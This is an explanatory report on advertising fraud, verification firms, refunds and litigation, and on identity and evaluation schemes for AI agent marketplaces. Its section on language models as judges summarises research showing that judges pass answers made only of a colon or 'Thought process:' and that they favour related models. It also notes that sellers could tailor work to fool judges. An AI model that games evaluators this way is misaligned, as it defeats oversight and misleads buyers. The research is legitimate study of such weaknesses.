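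Vekaria and colleagues found about 79,000 accounts that more than one site listed. The largest was listed by nearly 9,000 sites. Sites with different owners shared 85% of the accounts that at least one known misinformation site listed, and 41% of the others. This is only indirect evidence of pooling, because a site can write any account number in its own file. The researchers therefore loaded 669 misinformation sites and examined the ad requests, which confirmed that 297 shared accounts were in use across 38 exchanges.

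The researchers also saw ads from 55 major brands on the misinformation sites. More than half of the sites in dark pools had such ads, compared with less than a third of the others. This doesn't prove that pooling attracted the brands, since sites in pools may differ in other ways. Of the 11 brands that replied, eight had not known about the ads and did not want them there.

Many pools exist for a legitimate reason. Large exchanges often turn away small publishers, which then sell through an intermediary's account alongside hundreds of other sites. The intermediary decides which sites to admit, and the exchange may never examine them individually.

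For *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq spent nine months warning publishers, ad networks and advertisers about dark pools. Of the ad networks they contacted, 81.6% fixed pools in their own systems. The networks could evidently have acted earlier, but the researchers point out that a network sells fewer ads when it closes a pool.

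### Gannett and Forbes

A bid can describe the wrong page even when the right company is selling. From May 2021 to March 2022, code on the websites of Gannett, the largest US newspaper publisher, gave exchanges the address of a different Gannett page from the one the reader was viewing. Braedon Vickers, an independent researcher, discovered the error. Adalytics, a company that analyses ad records, then examined more than 1,600 page views. The code that set up the auction named the wrong page in every one and the wrong website in 86%.

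In one case, a reader opened a *USA Today* article about a man who had raided the US Capitol. The auction listed the page as a 2016 article about restaurants in Maryland, with that article's keywords and brand-safety labels. An advertiser that avoided news about political violence could have bought the space without knowing what the page was really about.

Adalytics concluded that this was almost certainly not fraud, because Gannett had nothing obvious to gain. But the mistake tested other companies' checks, because for nine months exchanges sold the space, large advertisers bid on it, and four verification firms received data that could have revealed the error. Requests to Amazon and OpenX always contained the correct address. Adalytics suggests that OpenX may prevent publishers from entering the address themselves, which would be safer than trusting what they enter.

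Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* compares articles on the main Forbes site, www.forbes.com, with others on www3.forbes.com. A normal article showed about 3–10 ads, but a 52-slide slideshow on www3 showed one reader more than 200. The main site got over 90% of its readers from searches and direct visits, while www3 got more than 70% from paid ads on other websites.

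When some of the www3 ad space went through a server run by the ad company Media.net, four exchanges described it to buyers as www.forbes.com. Some buyers had blocked www3, but their ads ran there anyway. The wrong descriptions stopped on 22 March 2024, after *The Wall Street Journal* contacted Forbes, and the www3 pages closed to the public on 2 April.

Forbes was entitled to sell space on both versions of its site, so confirming the seller would not have protected these buyers. Records such as ads.txt show who may sell space but not whether it is worth buying, and they have no effect unless buyers check them and refuse offers that don't match. Cryptographic signatures have the same limit. Under ads.cert, a standard proposed by IAB Tech Lab, publishers sign their ad requests, but a Gannett site could have put a valid signature on a request that named the wrong page.

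### Identity schemes for AI agents

Companies are now building similar systems for AI agents. An agent may need to prove who runs it and, when it spends a person's money, that the person agreed.

| Scheme | What someone proves or signs | Who does it | What a merchant can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry | Control of a web domain | The company offering the agent | That company controls the domain, and the agent's address works |
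| Web Bot Auth | Each web request | The agent's operator | The request came from someone with the operator's key |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay | The agent's requests to a shop | The agent's operator | A known operator's agent is at the checkout |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The shopper's instructions or final basket | The shopper; the shop also signs the basket | The shopper approved this basket, or set limits for the agent |

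The Agent Registry is a public directory of advertising agents, such as those that sell ad space. A company registers for free, then proves that it controls its web domain by adding a code to the domain's settings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the registry is also supposed to match each company with its ID in the industry's privacy system. On 11 March 2026, the registry had ten entries, including one for itself, and only PubMatic's had such an ID. The Desk's *IAB Tech Lab updates AI advertising framework with AAMP 2.3* (2026), which covers a July update to the wider programme, gives no newer count. The update requires human approval for spending outside set limits, which may protect a buyer more than a directory does. Like an ERC-8004 registration, a listing doesn't show that an agent does good work.

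### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is further along. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. The operator signs each request with the private key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy an agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says the signature has to cover the shop's web domain and an expiry time. It doesn't have to cover the page or the contents of an order, so a shop that wants proof of what an agent ordered has to ask for a signature that covers those contents too. Someone could also copy a signed request and send it again before it expires. The draft standard recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which doesn't check for repeats, suggests about a minute.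 If someone steals the private key, the agent's operator can only remove the matching public key from its website and wait for shops to update their stored copies.

Few agents signed their requests at the start of 2026. Of the 30 agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent did, and six others deliberately imitated ordinary Chrome users. Google has since begun signing some of its agent's requests, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working draft on 1 September, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

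Meta began signing requests from its Muse assistant around 12 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change but still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta. The researcher said that sites still need to examine browser fingerprints. DataDome sells that service, but the advice makes sense because a site can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fraud while most honest requests remain unsigned.

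A valid signature also doesn't show that an AI agent made the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity. The signature doesn't show how many independent customers there are either, because anyone can copy an agent together with its keys. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the copies are cryptographically identical, so a thousand signed visits may all come from one operator.

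Amazon's service for running agents shows how the problem of shared seller accounts could return. Amazon signs its customers' browser traffic with its own key, though it plans to introduce a key for each customer. Until then, a shop can't use the signature to tell a careful company's agent from a fraudster's, and blocking the key would block both.

### Proof that a person approved a purchase

Suppose a runner tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to $150. A signature from the agent's operator shows which company's software is placing the order. To confirm that the runner asked for shoes, the shop or the card network also needs a record of the runner's permission.

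In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard built their schemes on the same signing method as Web Bot Auth. Rijo notes that the technology has since supported the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. That payment proves the technology can work, but it is little evidence of how many shoppers use it.

In the original design of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a runner who is present signs the final basket, including the price. A runner who wants the agent to buy later signs instructions in advance, such as the $150 limit. The basket signature is stronger evidence because the runner has approved a particular pair of shoes at a particular price. With advance instructions, the agent could buy a poor pair for $149 without exceeding its authority. Either record could help settle a dispute over who should pay for a mistake.

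The credit-reporting company Experian links an AI shopping agent to a verified person and that person's device. In October 2026 it added monitoring by DataDome of what the agent does after it arrives. This is sensible because an attacker can hijack an agent after it has proved its identity. But the companies named no launch customer, price or start date (Rijo, 2026, *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*).

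The signature on an x402 payment doesn't reveal who owns the wallet. If wallets belonged to verified companies, researchers could identify the owners without tracing the wallets' funding. An operator that pays itself could still register several companies, though this would cost more than creating several wallets.

### The cost to newcomers and to privacy

Identity checks can exclude honest newcomers. Bashir and colleagues tried to become a publisher so they could test ads.txt directly, but every exchange they contacted required millions of visitors. The file is free, so the barrier was finding an exchange that would accept a small site.

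Agent operators could face the same barrier. Anyone can publish a signing key, but shops choose which keys to trust. Retailers already decide whether and how shopping agents may enter, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible two-tier web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions, as a promising way to protect websites. This would also favour companies that shops already know, such as Google and Meta.

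Privacy and accountability conflict too. If all of an operator's agents share one key, a shop learns which company runs the agent but not which customer sent it. This protects customers' privacy but makes it hard to isolate a dishonest one. If each customer has a separate key, shops can block one without affecting the rest, but they can also compare records to track customers from shop to shop.

Ad exchanges faced a similar choice, because sellers.json lets them keep a seller's name confidential. Vekaria and colleagues found that exchanges serving at least one misinformation site hid 46.1% of their sellers, compared with 0.1% for the other exchanges. An optional privacy exception can therefore leave much of a public record blank. The comparison doesn't prove that secrecy attracts bad sites, since the first group included very large exchanges such as Google's.

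A marketplace can avoid some of these drawbacks by asking for identity only where it matters. A seller of freight price data that is paid before delivery has little reason to know who the buyer is. Identity matters more when the marketplace counts that purchase towards the seller's ranking. The marketplace could let anonymous agents buy but leave their purchases out of the ranking, or count them only if the buyer puts down a deposit. New sellers whose first customers were anonymous would then rise more slowly in the ranking, but they could still trade.

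### Which frauds identity should reduce

The history of ads.txt suggests that mandatory signatures will greatly reduce impersonation if merchants reject invalid ones. Signatures will probably do little about sellers that pay themselves or deliver poor work under their own names.

A large agent marketplace could test this over six months by requiring signed identities from buyers and sellers in a random half of its service categories. It should leave its ranking rules unchanged to isolate the effect of the identity requirement. Independent auditors would count confirmed impersonations, trace a sample of payments to find sellers paying themselves, and grade a sample of the services delivered.

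Impersonations per 100,000 purchases should fall by at least half compared with the other categories. The share of payments that sellers make to themselves and the share of services that fail the quality check should each fall by less than a fifth. The prediction is wrong if any of these three results is outside its predicted range. Impersonators may move to the categories without signatures, which would make the requirement look more effective than it is. The auditors should therefore check that impersonation is lower across the whole marketplace than it was before the trial.

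## Who checks the counts, and who pays the checker

A signature can prove who sold an ad, but somebody still has to count the ads and decide which views were real. Advertisers pay verification firms to do this, and the firms' recent estimates of invalid traffic range from under 1% to over 40%.

### Why estimates run from one per cent to forty

One of the lowest figures for invalid traffic comes from TAG, which certifies companies against fraud. TAG's *US Ad Industry Extends Success in Fight Against Fraud* (2024) puts the US rate below 1% for the fourth year in a row. Fraudlogix's *The State of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide rate at 20.64%, and Anura's *New Executive Brief Warns CMOs* (2026) gives a figure of 40% by June 2026.

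| | Invalid traffic | What it sampled | What it counted | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | Under 1% | 745 billion US impressions from January to June 2024, supplied by large agency groups | Invalid traffic left after several rounds of filtering, where at least three companies in the sale held TAG's seal | Certification |
| Fraudlogix | 20.64% | 105.7 billion impressions worldwide in 2025, from its own sensors | Any impression with a "risk signal", including use of a VPN | Blocklists and detection, mainly to exchanges and publishers |
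| Anura | 25–28% in 2025, 40% by June 2026 | Traffic across "millions of webpages" | Traffic that Anura classifies as invalid | Detection, to marketers |

Firms could have reported all of these figures honestly. Suppose a publisher offers 1,000 impressions, of which 100 come from bots and 900 from people, and 100 of the people use a VPN, which hides their real internet address. A firm that flags every bot and every VPN user reports 20%, while one that flags only the bots reports 10%. The exchange and the buying platform then remove 85 of the bot impressions. The agency's verification firm examines the remaining 915, recognises 8 of the 15 that come from bots, and reports 0.9%. The true rate among those 915 is 1.6%, which none of the firms reports.

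TAG's own data show a drop of this size. TAG's *US Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2024) gives an average fraud rate of 9.96% for traffic with little or no filtering, based on data from four verification firms, and 0.92% for traffic that agencies bought through certified companies. TAG concludes that industry programmes saved advertisers $10.8 billion in 2023. But it applies the higher rate to the whole $118.2 billion US market for display and video ads, and the lower rate to only $106.4 billion. Applying both rates to the smaller total gives savings of about $9.6 billion.

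Fraudlogix's global average also depends heavily on where its sensors are, because the rates it found range from 0.85% in Belgium to 67.52% in Honduras. It multiplies US spending by the global rate to estimate that $37 billion is at risk. Using its US rate of 23.69% would give about $43 billion. Both calculations assume that invalid impressions cost as much as valid ones.

Anura says advertisers lost about $165 billion of the more than $750 billion they spent in 2025. That is at most 22%, less than the lowest fraud rate it reports for the year. Anura also doesn't explain in its announcement how it chose the pages. If they belong mostly to its customers, the rate is probably too high for the market as a whole, because companies that suspect fraud are more likely to buy fraud detection.

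The firms also disagree on whether the rate is rising or falling. Anura's rate rose from 26% in January 2026 to 31% in February, according to EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%*. Fraudlogix's *Ad Fraud Statistics* (2026) shows a fall to 18.12% in the first quarter. Figures from two other companies that sell fraud detection are even further apart. Spider Labs' *New Analysis Finds 64.9% of Ad Fraud Comes From Repeat Actors* uses an average of 4.81% for 2025, and FraudScore's *Mid-Year 2026* (2026) reports 54.3% for the first half of 2026.

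A low fraud rate helps TAG sell certification, while a high one helps the others sell detection. A verification firm can use both high and low figures. DoubleVerify (2025) calls ad fraud a $70 billion problem in the US alone, but says that bots that identify themselves account for less than 0.03% of impressions when customers use its screening.

### Ads shown to known bots

All of these estimates depend on someone's judgement of which visitors are bots. In March 2025 the research company Adalytics avoided this problem by starting with visitors known to be bots. Its report *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* uses records from three web crawlers, none of which tries to earn ad money. HTTP Archive's crawler identifies itself as a bot. URLScan.io, which opens web pages to look for security threats, usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. So does the third crawler, whose owner asked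 to remain anonymous.

The crawlers had saved the code that came with each ad. Adalytics used it to identify the exchanges and buying platforms involved and, in some cases, the extra services billed to the advertiser. For example, some US Navy ads carried a label for DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance charge, although they were served to bots in data centres.

The most precise result concerns Integral Ad Science (IAS), because its tool for publishers sends the browser a visible classification of each visit. Adalytics found that the tool classified declared bots as human 17% of the time and undeclared bots as human 77% of the time. It sometimes labelled the same page view both human and bot, and ads sometimes appeared even when it had identified a bot.

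Adalytics gave no comparable rate for DoubleVerify, but a publisher told AdExchanger that it had compared DoubleVerify's classifications with URLScan's records and found that DoubleVerify had labelled 21% of the bot's visits as human. The evidence on HUMAN is less direct. Several exchanges that had announced partnerships with HUMAN sold ads that were shown to the crawlers. According to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, it was unclear whether HUMAN had missed the bots or the exchanges had ignored its warnings.

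Declared bots are easy to stop. When Adalytics set an ordinary browser to identify itself as HTTP Archive's crawler, the websites of Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* blocked it, but those of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* showed it ads.

### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify checks impressions twice, once before an advertiser bids and again after the ad appears. It replied that if the first check lets a bot through, the second removes the impression from the count of billable ads. It said it had done this in every example it received before publication. It also said that some buying platforms don't pass on a visitor's declared identity before the bid, so the first check may lack the information it needs.

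The Media Rating Council took a similar view, objecting that Adalytics had looked only at filtering before the bid, according to MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report*. Google told AdExchanger that it may deliberately show an ad to a suspected bot to avoid revealing that it has detected the bot. That makes sense for a disguised bot, but not for a crawler that identifies itself.

DoubleVerify was right that much of the evidence came from URLScan, which doesn't normally identify itself as a bot. The company's answer to the publisher's test is also reasonable, because a bot that imitates a person is much harder to catch, and stricter screening would exclude more real readers. But neither point explains why bots that did identify themselves received ads for years.

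Removing an impression from the billable count doesn't automatically return the advertiser's money. DoubleVerify corrects its own count, and the advertiser then has to reconcile it with the buying platform's bill. Ad buyers told *The Wall Street Journal* that they rarely ask for refunds because verification firms report so few bots, according to a passage DoubleVerify quotes. A firm that misses bots thus gives its customers less reason to look for them. Some advertisers pay millions of dollars a year for screening before the bid, and buyers told AdExchanger that they owe this fee whether or not the screening works.

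### What the crawlers' records can settle

The records prove that ad companies showed ads to bots, including bots that identified themselves as bots. They can't show how common this was, because every visitor in the data is a bot and there are no human views for comparison. They also can't show which company failed, because several may handle one ad. Adalytics itself disclaims any conclusion about scale or fault.

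The main dispute is whether advertisers paid for ads shown to declared bots, and both sides rely on private records. Adalytics says that some of its clients' log files and invoices suggested they had, but its published results use only public data. DoubleVerify based its answer on its own records for examples that other people chose.

An independent auditor could settle the question by drawing 1,000 ads at random from HTTP Archive's records and asking the advertisers for their final invoices, after refunds. If almost none of the 1,000 appear on the invoices, DoubleVerify is right about billing. If several hundred do, the second check doesn't protect customers as DoubleVerify claims.

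### The lawsuit and the changes of ownership

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in a federal court in Maryland in 2025. On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of the case to continue, including the claims of false advertising and defamation. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that he dismissed a claim of interference with business relations, though DoubleVerify may revise and refile it.

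The ruling doesn't decide who was right about the bots, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) describes the reasoning in a blog post, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*. Adalytics argued that its findings were protected scientific opinion. The judge disagreed, partly because Adalytics had published them on its own company website. He also gave weight to its statement about invoices, which a reader could take to mean that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for bots. DoubleVerify also alleges that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as its customers' ads had no apparent connection to the company.

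Adalytics has a commercial interest too. It sells a service that competes with DoubleVerify's, and Tushnet cites a statement on Adalytics's website that the company publishes such work partly to attract clients. To win the false advertising claim, DoubleVerify will have to prove that attracting clients was the motive for the report.

On the day the report came out, Senator Mark Warner asked the Justice Department to investigate whether verification firms had failed to deliver services the government had paid for. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission to look into false advertising. Neither agency has to act on his letters.

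Both companies have since gained new commercial ties. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, agreed in August 2026 to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion (MediaPost, *Nielsen To Buy DoubleVerify For $2.15B*, 2026) and had completed the purchase by early December (afaqs!, *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify*, 2026). In September, BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 ad platforms, began offering Adalytics' audits free to the companies whose ad space it carries. Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*, asks whether an exchange can audit supply that it earns money from routing. The audits are also optional, so the worst sellers can decline them.

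### Platforms that grade themselves

Large platforms such as Google and Facebook sell the ads, count the views and send the bill. Outside auditors review part of this work. Google's *Description of Methodology* lists clicks, impressions and video views among the counts it submits for accreditation. But advertisers can rarely repeat the count themselves.

For *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2016), Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues uploaded videos to five portals, including YouTube, and sent bots to watch them. On YouTube they also bought ads on their own videos, so they could compare the public view count with their bill. In one test, bots made 150 views. The public count included 25 of them, but Google charged for 91.

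YouTube detected fake views much better than the other portals did. The gap between 25 and 91 is troubling because Google apparently knew enough to reject views for one purpose but still charged advertisers for them. Google could refund the money later, but the advertiser bore the cost until then. The test was small and is now a decade old, so its method is more useful today than its numbers.

A platform can also miscount without any bots. In September 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos, because it had divided the total viewing time by only the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. If four people watched for one second and six watched for 16 seconds, the true average would be 10 seconds, but Facebook would have reported 16.7. It estimated that the error had inflated the average by 60–80%. Facebook said the error had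 not affected bills, but a longer viewing time makes video ads look like a better purchase. Advertisers sued, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $40 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Another suit concerns Facebook's estimate of how many people an ad could reach. In 2017 an analyst noticed that Facebook told advertisers they could reach 41 million Americans aged 18 to 24, about 10 million more than the census counted. Advertisers argue that the company presented accounts, including duplicates and fakes, as people. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed them to seek damages as a group, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal.

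### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A checker might count poorly because it lacks skill or because of how it is paid. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat separated these explanations better than any study of advertising has. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's regulator and 473 factories over two years. In about half of the factories, chosen at random, they changed the system as follows:

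- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the difference. The factories also reduced their pollution.

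The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little without the repeat measurements. The factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, and an ad exchange or agent marketplace may not have one.

Advertising only partly resembles the old system in Gujarat. Advertisers hire verification firms to check publishers, which is better than letting publishers choose their own checkers. But these firms also sell to publishers. IAS earned $15.7 million from them in the first quarter of 2024, according to a company filing that Adalytics cites. Within an advertiser, the marketing team that bought the ads often also chooses the firm that checks them, and a low bot rate makes the team look competent. Agencies supplied the data for TAG's benchmark, which covered campaigns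 they had bought.

### Paying someone to judge an agent's work

Agent marketplaces could avoid some of these conflicts by deciding, while they are still small, who hires the checker. In one common design, the buyer's money goes to a neutral account instead of to the seller. The seller delivers the work, an evaluator judges it, and the money then goes to the seller or back to the buyer. This protects the buyer of a $500 report, but it makes little sense for a typical x402 purchase, which costs about one cent. Just approving a payment in the AgentValve system cost at least four times that, and an evaluator also has to read the work.

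A marketplace could instead evaluate a small random sample of purchases. Suppose each evaluation costs 5 cents, and each seller puts down a $1 deposit per purchase and loses both the deposit and the payment if its work fails. By the profit formula for fake clicks, a seller that can produce worthless work for free makes money only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1%. Checking 2% of purchases would be enough even if evaluations caught only half of the bad work. This would cost an average of 0.1 cents per purchase, the same as Coinbase's fee for handling a payment.

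Wrongly rejecting good work is the larger problem. If the evaluator does this to 5% of good work, an honest seller loses its deposit on one purchase in a thousand. This costs the seller an average of 0.1 cents per purchase, or a tenth of its revenue. Sellers would therefore need a way to appeal, and a smaller deposit may be better if the evaluator is unreliable.

An evaluator can also do the job again and compare the results. This works well for a calculation with one correct answer. Freight prices change, so the evaluator would have to request them at almost the same moment as the original agent. Two lawyers can write different but equally good analyses, so a mismatch in legal work proves little.

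Evaluators may also have an incentive to approve everything without looking. If 99% of sellers are honest, an evaluator that does this will be right 99% of the time and still collect its fee. A marketplace could guard against this by having someone else repeat a few of the checks, as the Gujarat researchers did. It could also slip in work with known faults, much as ad researchers used decoy ads.

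The seller should not choose the evaluator. The marketplace could assign one at random, and a small charge on every purchase could fund the evaluator's pay. A group of buyers would be a better choice than the marketplace to run the fund, because a marketplace that earns a percentage of sales would gain from lenient evaluators.

### Language models as judges

Human experts cost too much to judge small purchases, so most evaluators will probably be language models. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick the objectively right answer from pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. Today's models are much stronger, but so are the models whose work they would have to judge.

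A seller can also tailor its work to the judge instead of the buyer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. Answers consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:" often passed. Additional training made a judge much more resistant to these tricks, but only after the researchers had found them. A seller that can submit thousands of cheap jobs can search for new tricks.

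Judges also favour related models. For *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on text from different large models, then used the large models as judges. The judges tended to prefer the small models trained on their own text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a broader bias. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

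In a market, this bias would reward sellers for using the same model as the judge. It could also hide errors, because a judge is less likely to flag a mistake it would make itself. Choosing a judge from another company helps, but the same research found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. It is safer to draw the judge at random from several companies' models and have people grade a sample of its decisions.

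### When a buyer can check the goods itself

If a buying agent can inspect what it bought, it may not need an evaluator at all. This is a good objection for services such as coding, but every cheap check can miss something:

| Purchase | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freight price | Ask a second seller | Both may copy the same outdated source |
| Computer code | Run tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
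| Legal analysis | Confirm that the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is sound |
| Advertising | Count the sales that followed | Whether the buyers would have bought anyway |

A check can also cost little but still be expensive relative to the purchase. If an agent pays one seller a cent for a freight price, paying a second seller a cent to confirm it doubles the cost. An agent that buys thousands of prices can afford to check one in fifty, but an agent that needs only one price has to trust the seller or pay twice.

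Sellers may treat inspections differently from ordinary business. The Trapdoor apps, for example, behaved normally when the user was likely a security researcher. A seller that recognises a test purchase could likewise send its best work. Buyers should therefore check ordinary orders, placed from their usual wallets, after delivery.

Inspection also protects only the buyer who does it. An operator that pays itself doesn't care whether the goods are any good, so it never rejects them, and its payments still raise the count that other buyers see.

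## Who bears the losses

In advertising, the advertiser is the first to pay for the fakes that filters and auditors miss. Refunds can then move the loss to the ad platform, and lower bids can move it to honest publishers.

### What happens to a $100,000 budget

Suppose an advertiser has $100,000 to spend through an ad platform, and $10,000 of it would go to fake events. The platform filters out $4,000 of the fakes before billing, so the advertiser pays $96,000. Later the platform finds another $1,000 of fakes and credits the advertiser for them. The advertiser has now paid $95,000, of which $5,000 (5.3%) went to fake events.

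If the platform passes 70% of each payment to the publisher, the $10,000 ends up as follows:

| Fake events | What the advertiser pays in the end | Who keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 filtered before billing | Nothing | Nobody |
| $1,000 credited later | Nothing | Depends on whether the platform has already paid the publisher |
| $5,000 never detected | $5,000 | Publishers of the fakes keep $3,500 and the platform keeps $1,500 |

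If the platform finds the $1,000 of fakes before it pays the publisher, it withholds the publisher's $700, gives up its own $300 and refunds the advertiser in full. If it has already paid a publisher that has since disappeared, it has to cover that $700 of the refund with its own money. A platform that catches the fraud before paying could also withhold the $700 and give the advertiser no credit. It would then keep the whole $1,000, and the advertiser would bear the loss even though the platform had caught the fraud.

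Advertisers that know about the undetected $5,000 will bid less. Suppose they all cut every bid by 5.3%, and publishers still sell the same ads. The advertiser in the example then pays $90,000 and gets $90,000 worth of real ads, so it loses nothing. About $4,700 of its payment still goes to fakes. Honest publishers now bear the whole loss, because their real ads bring in about $85,300 before the platform takes its share, down from $90,000.

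In practice, honest publishers would usually bear only part of the loss from fraud. Some advertisers don't adjust their bids, and in an auction with little competition the price may not fall at all. Advertisers can also keep paying full price to a newspaper they trust and cut their bids for unfamiliar sites, in which case small honest publishers lose the most.

Exaggerated estimates of fraud make this worse. If advertisers believed that 20% of the ads they paid for were fake and cut their bids by 20%, real ads would bring in only $72,000. Honest sellers would lose $18,000, although the fakes took just $4,000.

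### Lane's Gifts and the $90 million settlement

Advertisers have tried to recover such losses in court. In February 2005, Lane's Gifts and Collectibles and Caulfield Investigations sued Google, Yahoo and others in Arkansas for charging them for fake clicks. The judge approved Google's $90 million settlement in July 2006. *Green Lights For Google's Click Fraud Settlement* (Boulton, 2006) reports that it consisted of $60 million in advertising credits and $30 million in legal fees. Only the lawyers received cash, and Google did not admit liability.

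Google normally let advertisers claim refunds only within 60 days of a suspicious click, but it agreed to accept claims going back to 2002, when it began charging by the click (Google, 2006).

JURIST's *Judge approves $90M settlement in Google ‘click fraud’ lawsuit* (2006) puts the settlement credits at $4.50 for every $1,000 that advertisers had spent over four and a half years. The Honolulu Advertiser puts them at $3.80. A shop that had spent $100,000 could expect about $380 to $450. This may have covered a small part of its loss or most of it, because nobody knew how many clicks were fake.

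A credit is also worth less than cash. Advertisers could spend the credits only on more Google ads, so a shop that had given up on Google because of click fraud had to start advertising there again to benefit. Google gave up only what it would otherwise have earned from the ad space.

### AdTrader and the money that Google withheld

The next large case concerned fraud that Google said it had caught. AdTrader bought ads for advertisers and also sold ad space for publishers through Google's exchange. In May 2017 Google suspended AdTrader's exchange account for breaking its policies and withheld $477,578 that the account had earned.

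Business Insider reports that, according to the complaint, a Google employee said the money would go back to the advertisers. AdTrader could check because its own clients had bought some of the ads. AdTrader said that no refund arrived and that it repaid its clients itself. An ordinary publisher could not have found this out, since it doesn't see the advertisers' accounts.

The Mercury News (2017) quotes Google's reply that its refund policy "is currently being expanded" to cover ads bought through DoubleClick Bid Manager, the buying platform AdTrader had used. This suggests the policy had not fully covered those ads before. Bucher (2022) notes that the lawsuit cited an August 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article in which advertisers said Google refunded at most 10% of what they had spent on invalid traffic. At that rate, the $1,000 credit in the example would have been at most $100.

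A Google engineer later testified that the company had withheld an estimated $75 million linked to spending through its own products. Mi3's *Google to refund advertisers as fraud case rumbles on* reports that Google blamed technical problems, including in its billing systems, and offered to pay refunds. That explanation is plausible, but a platform has less reason to hurry to fix billing faults that leave it with the money than faults that cost it money.

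The lawsuit took almost five years. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2018 and let AdTrader revise some of them, according to Law360's *AdTrader, Inc. v. Google LLC*. The blog post *advertisers claim against google for insufficient credits for bad clicks continues* (2019) reports that part of the advertisers' contract claim then survived, as did their claim that Google had misled them about refunds.

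Google settled with advertisers in 2022 for $7 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* shows how uncertain the advertisers' loss was. Their expert first estimated it at $0.3 million to $7.5 million, then at $2.7 million to $111 million after Google supplied new information, which Google later said was wrong. Google's expert put the damages at zero. Legal fees, expenses and an award to the lead plaintiff took $3.15 million, or 45% of the settlement.

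The settlement also left out the many advertisers whose contracts required disputes to go to private arbitration. Google, which billed for the ads, also set the terms for disputes, and Mi3 says it changed them in September 2017 to prevent group lawsuits.

Advertisers have won more from Google in a dispute unrelated to fraud. *Google LLC*, a page by the advertisers' law firm, Kessler Topaz, describes a $100 million settlement over where ads appeared and how Google priced some clicks. The court approved it in August 2025, about 14 years after the case began.

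### Google's credits in 2026

Google began telling advertisers more about its refunds on 12 November 2026, when it introduced the Invalid Traffic Overview Card, a panel in each advertiser's account. *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026) says the panel shows estimated savings, credits issued after billing, and reports for individual campaigns. In *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026), Google says it doesn't charge for invalid traffic and, when it finds such traffic after billing, gives a credit "where appropriate and possible".

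In the $100,000 example, the card would show $4,000 saved and $1,000 credited. It can't show the undetected $5,000, and it would look the same if Google had missed $50,000. A large saving may therefore mean that the filters work well or that the campaign attracts a lot of fraud. Dobler (2026), in *Google Ads macht ungültigen Traffic in einer Karte sichtbar*, points out that all the figures come from Google and that advertisers have 60 days to request a review. The limit was also 60 days in 2006.

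An older tool, the Invalid Activity Credit Report, is more useful for planning. It separates activity filtered before the invoice from activity credited afterwards, according to Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report*. PPC Land's *Google Ads documents Invalid Activity Credit Report for the first time* (2026) says the report covers search campaigns and Performance Max, Google's most automated kind of campaign.

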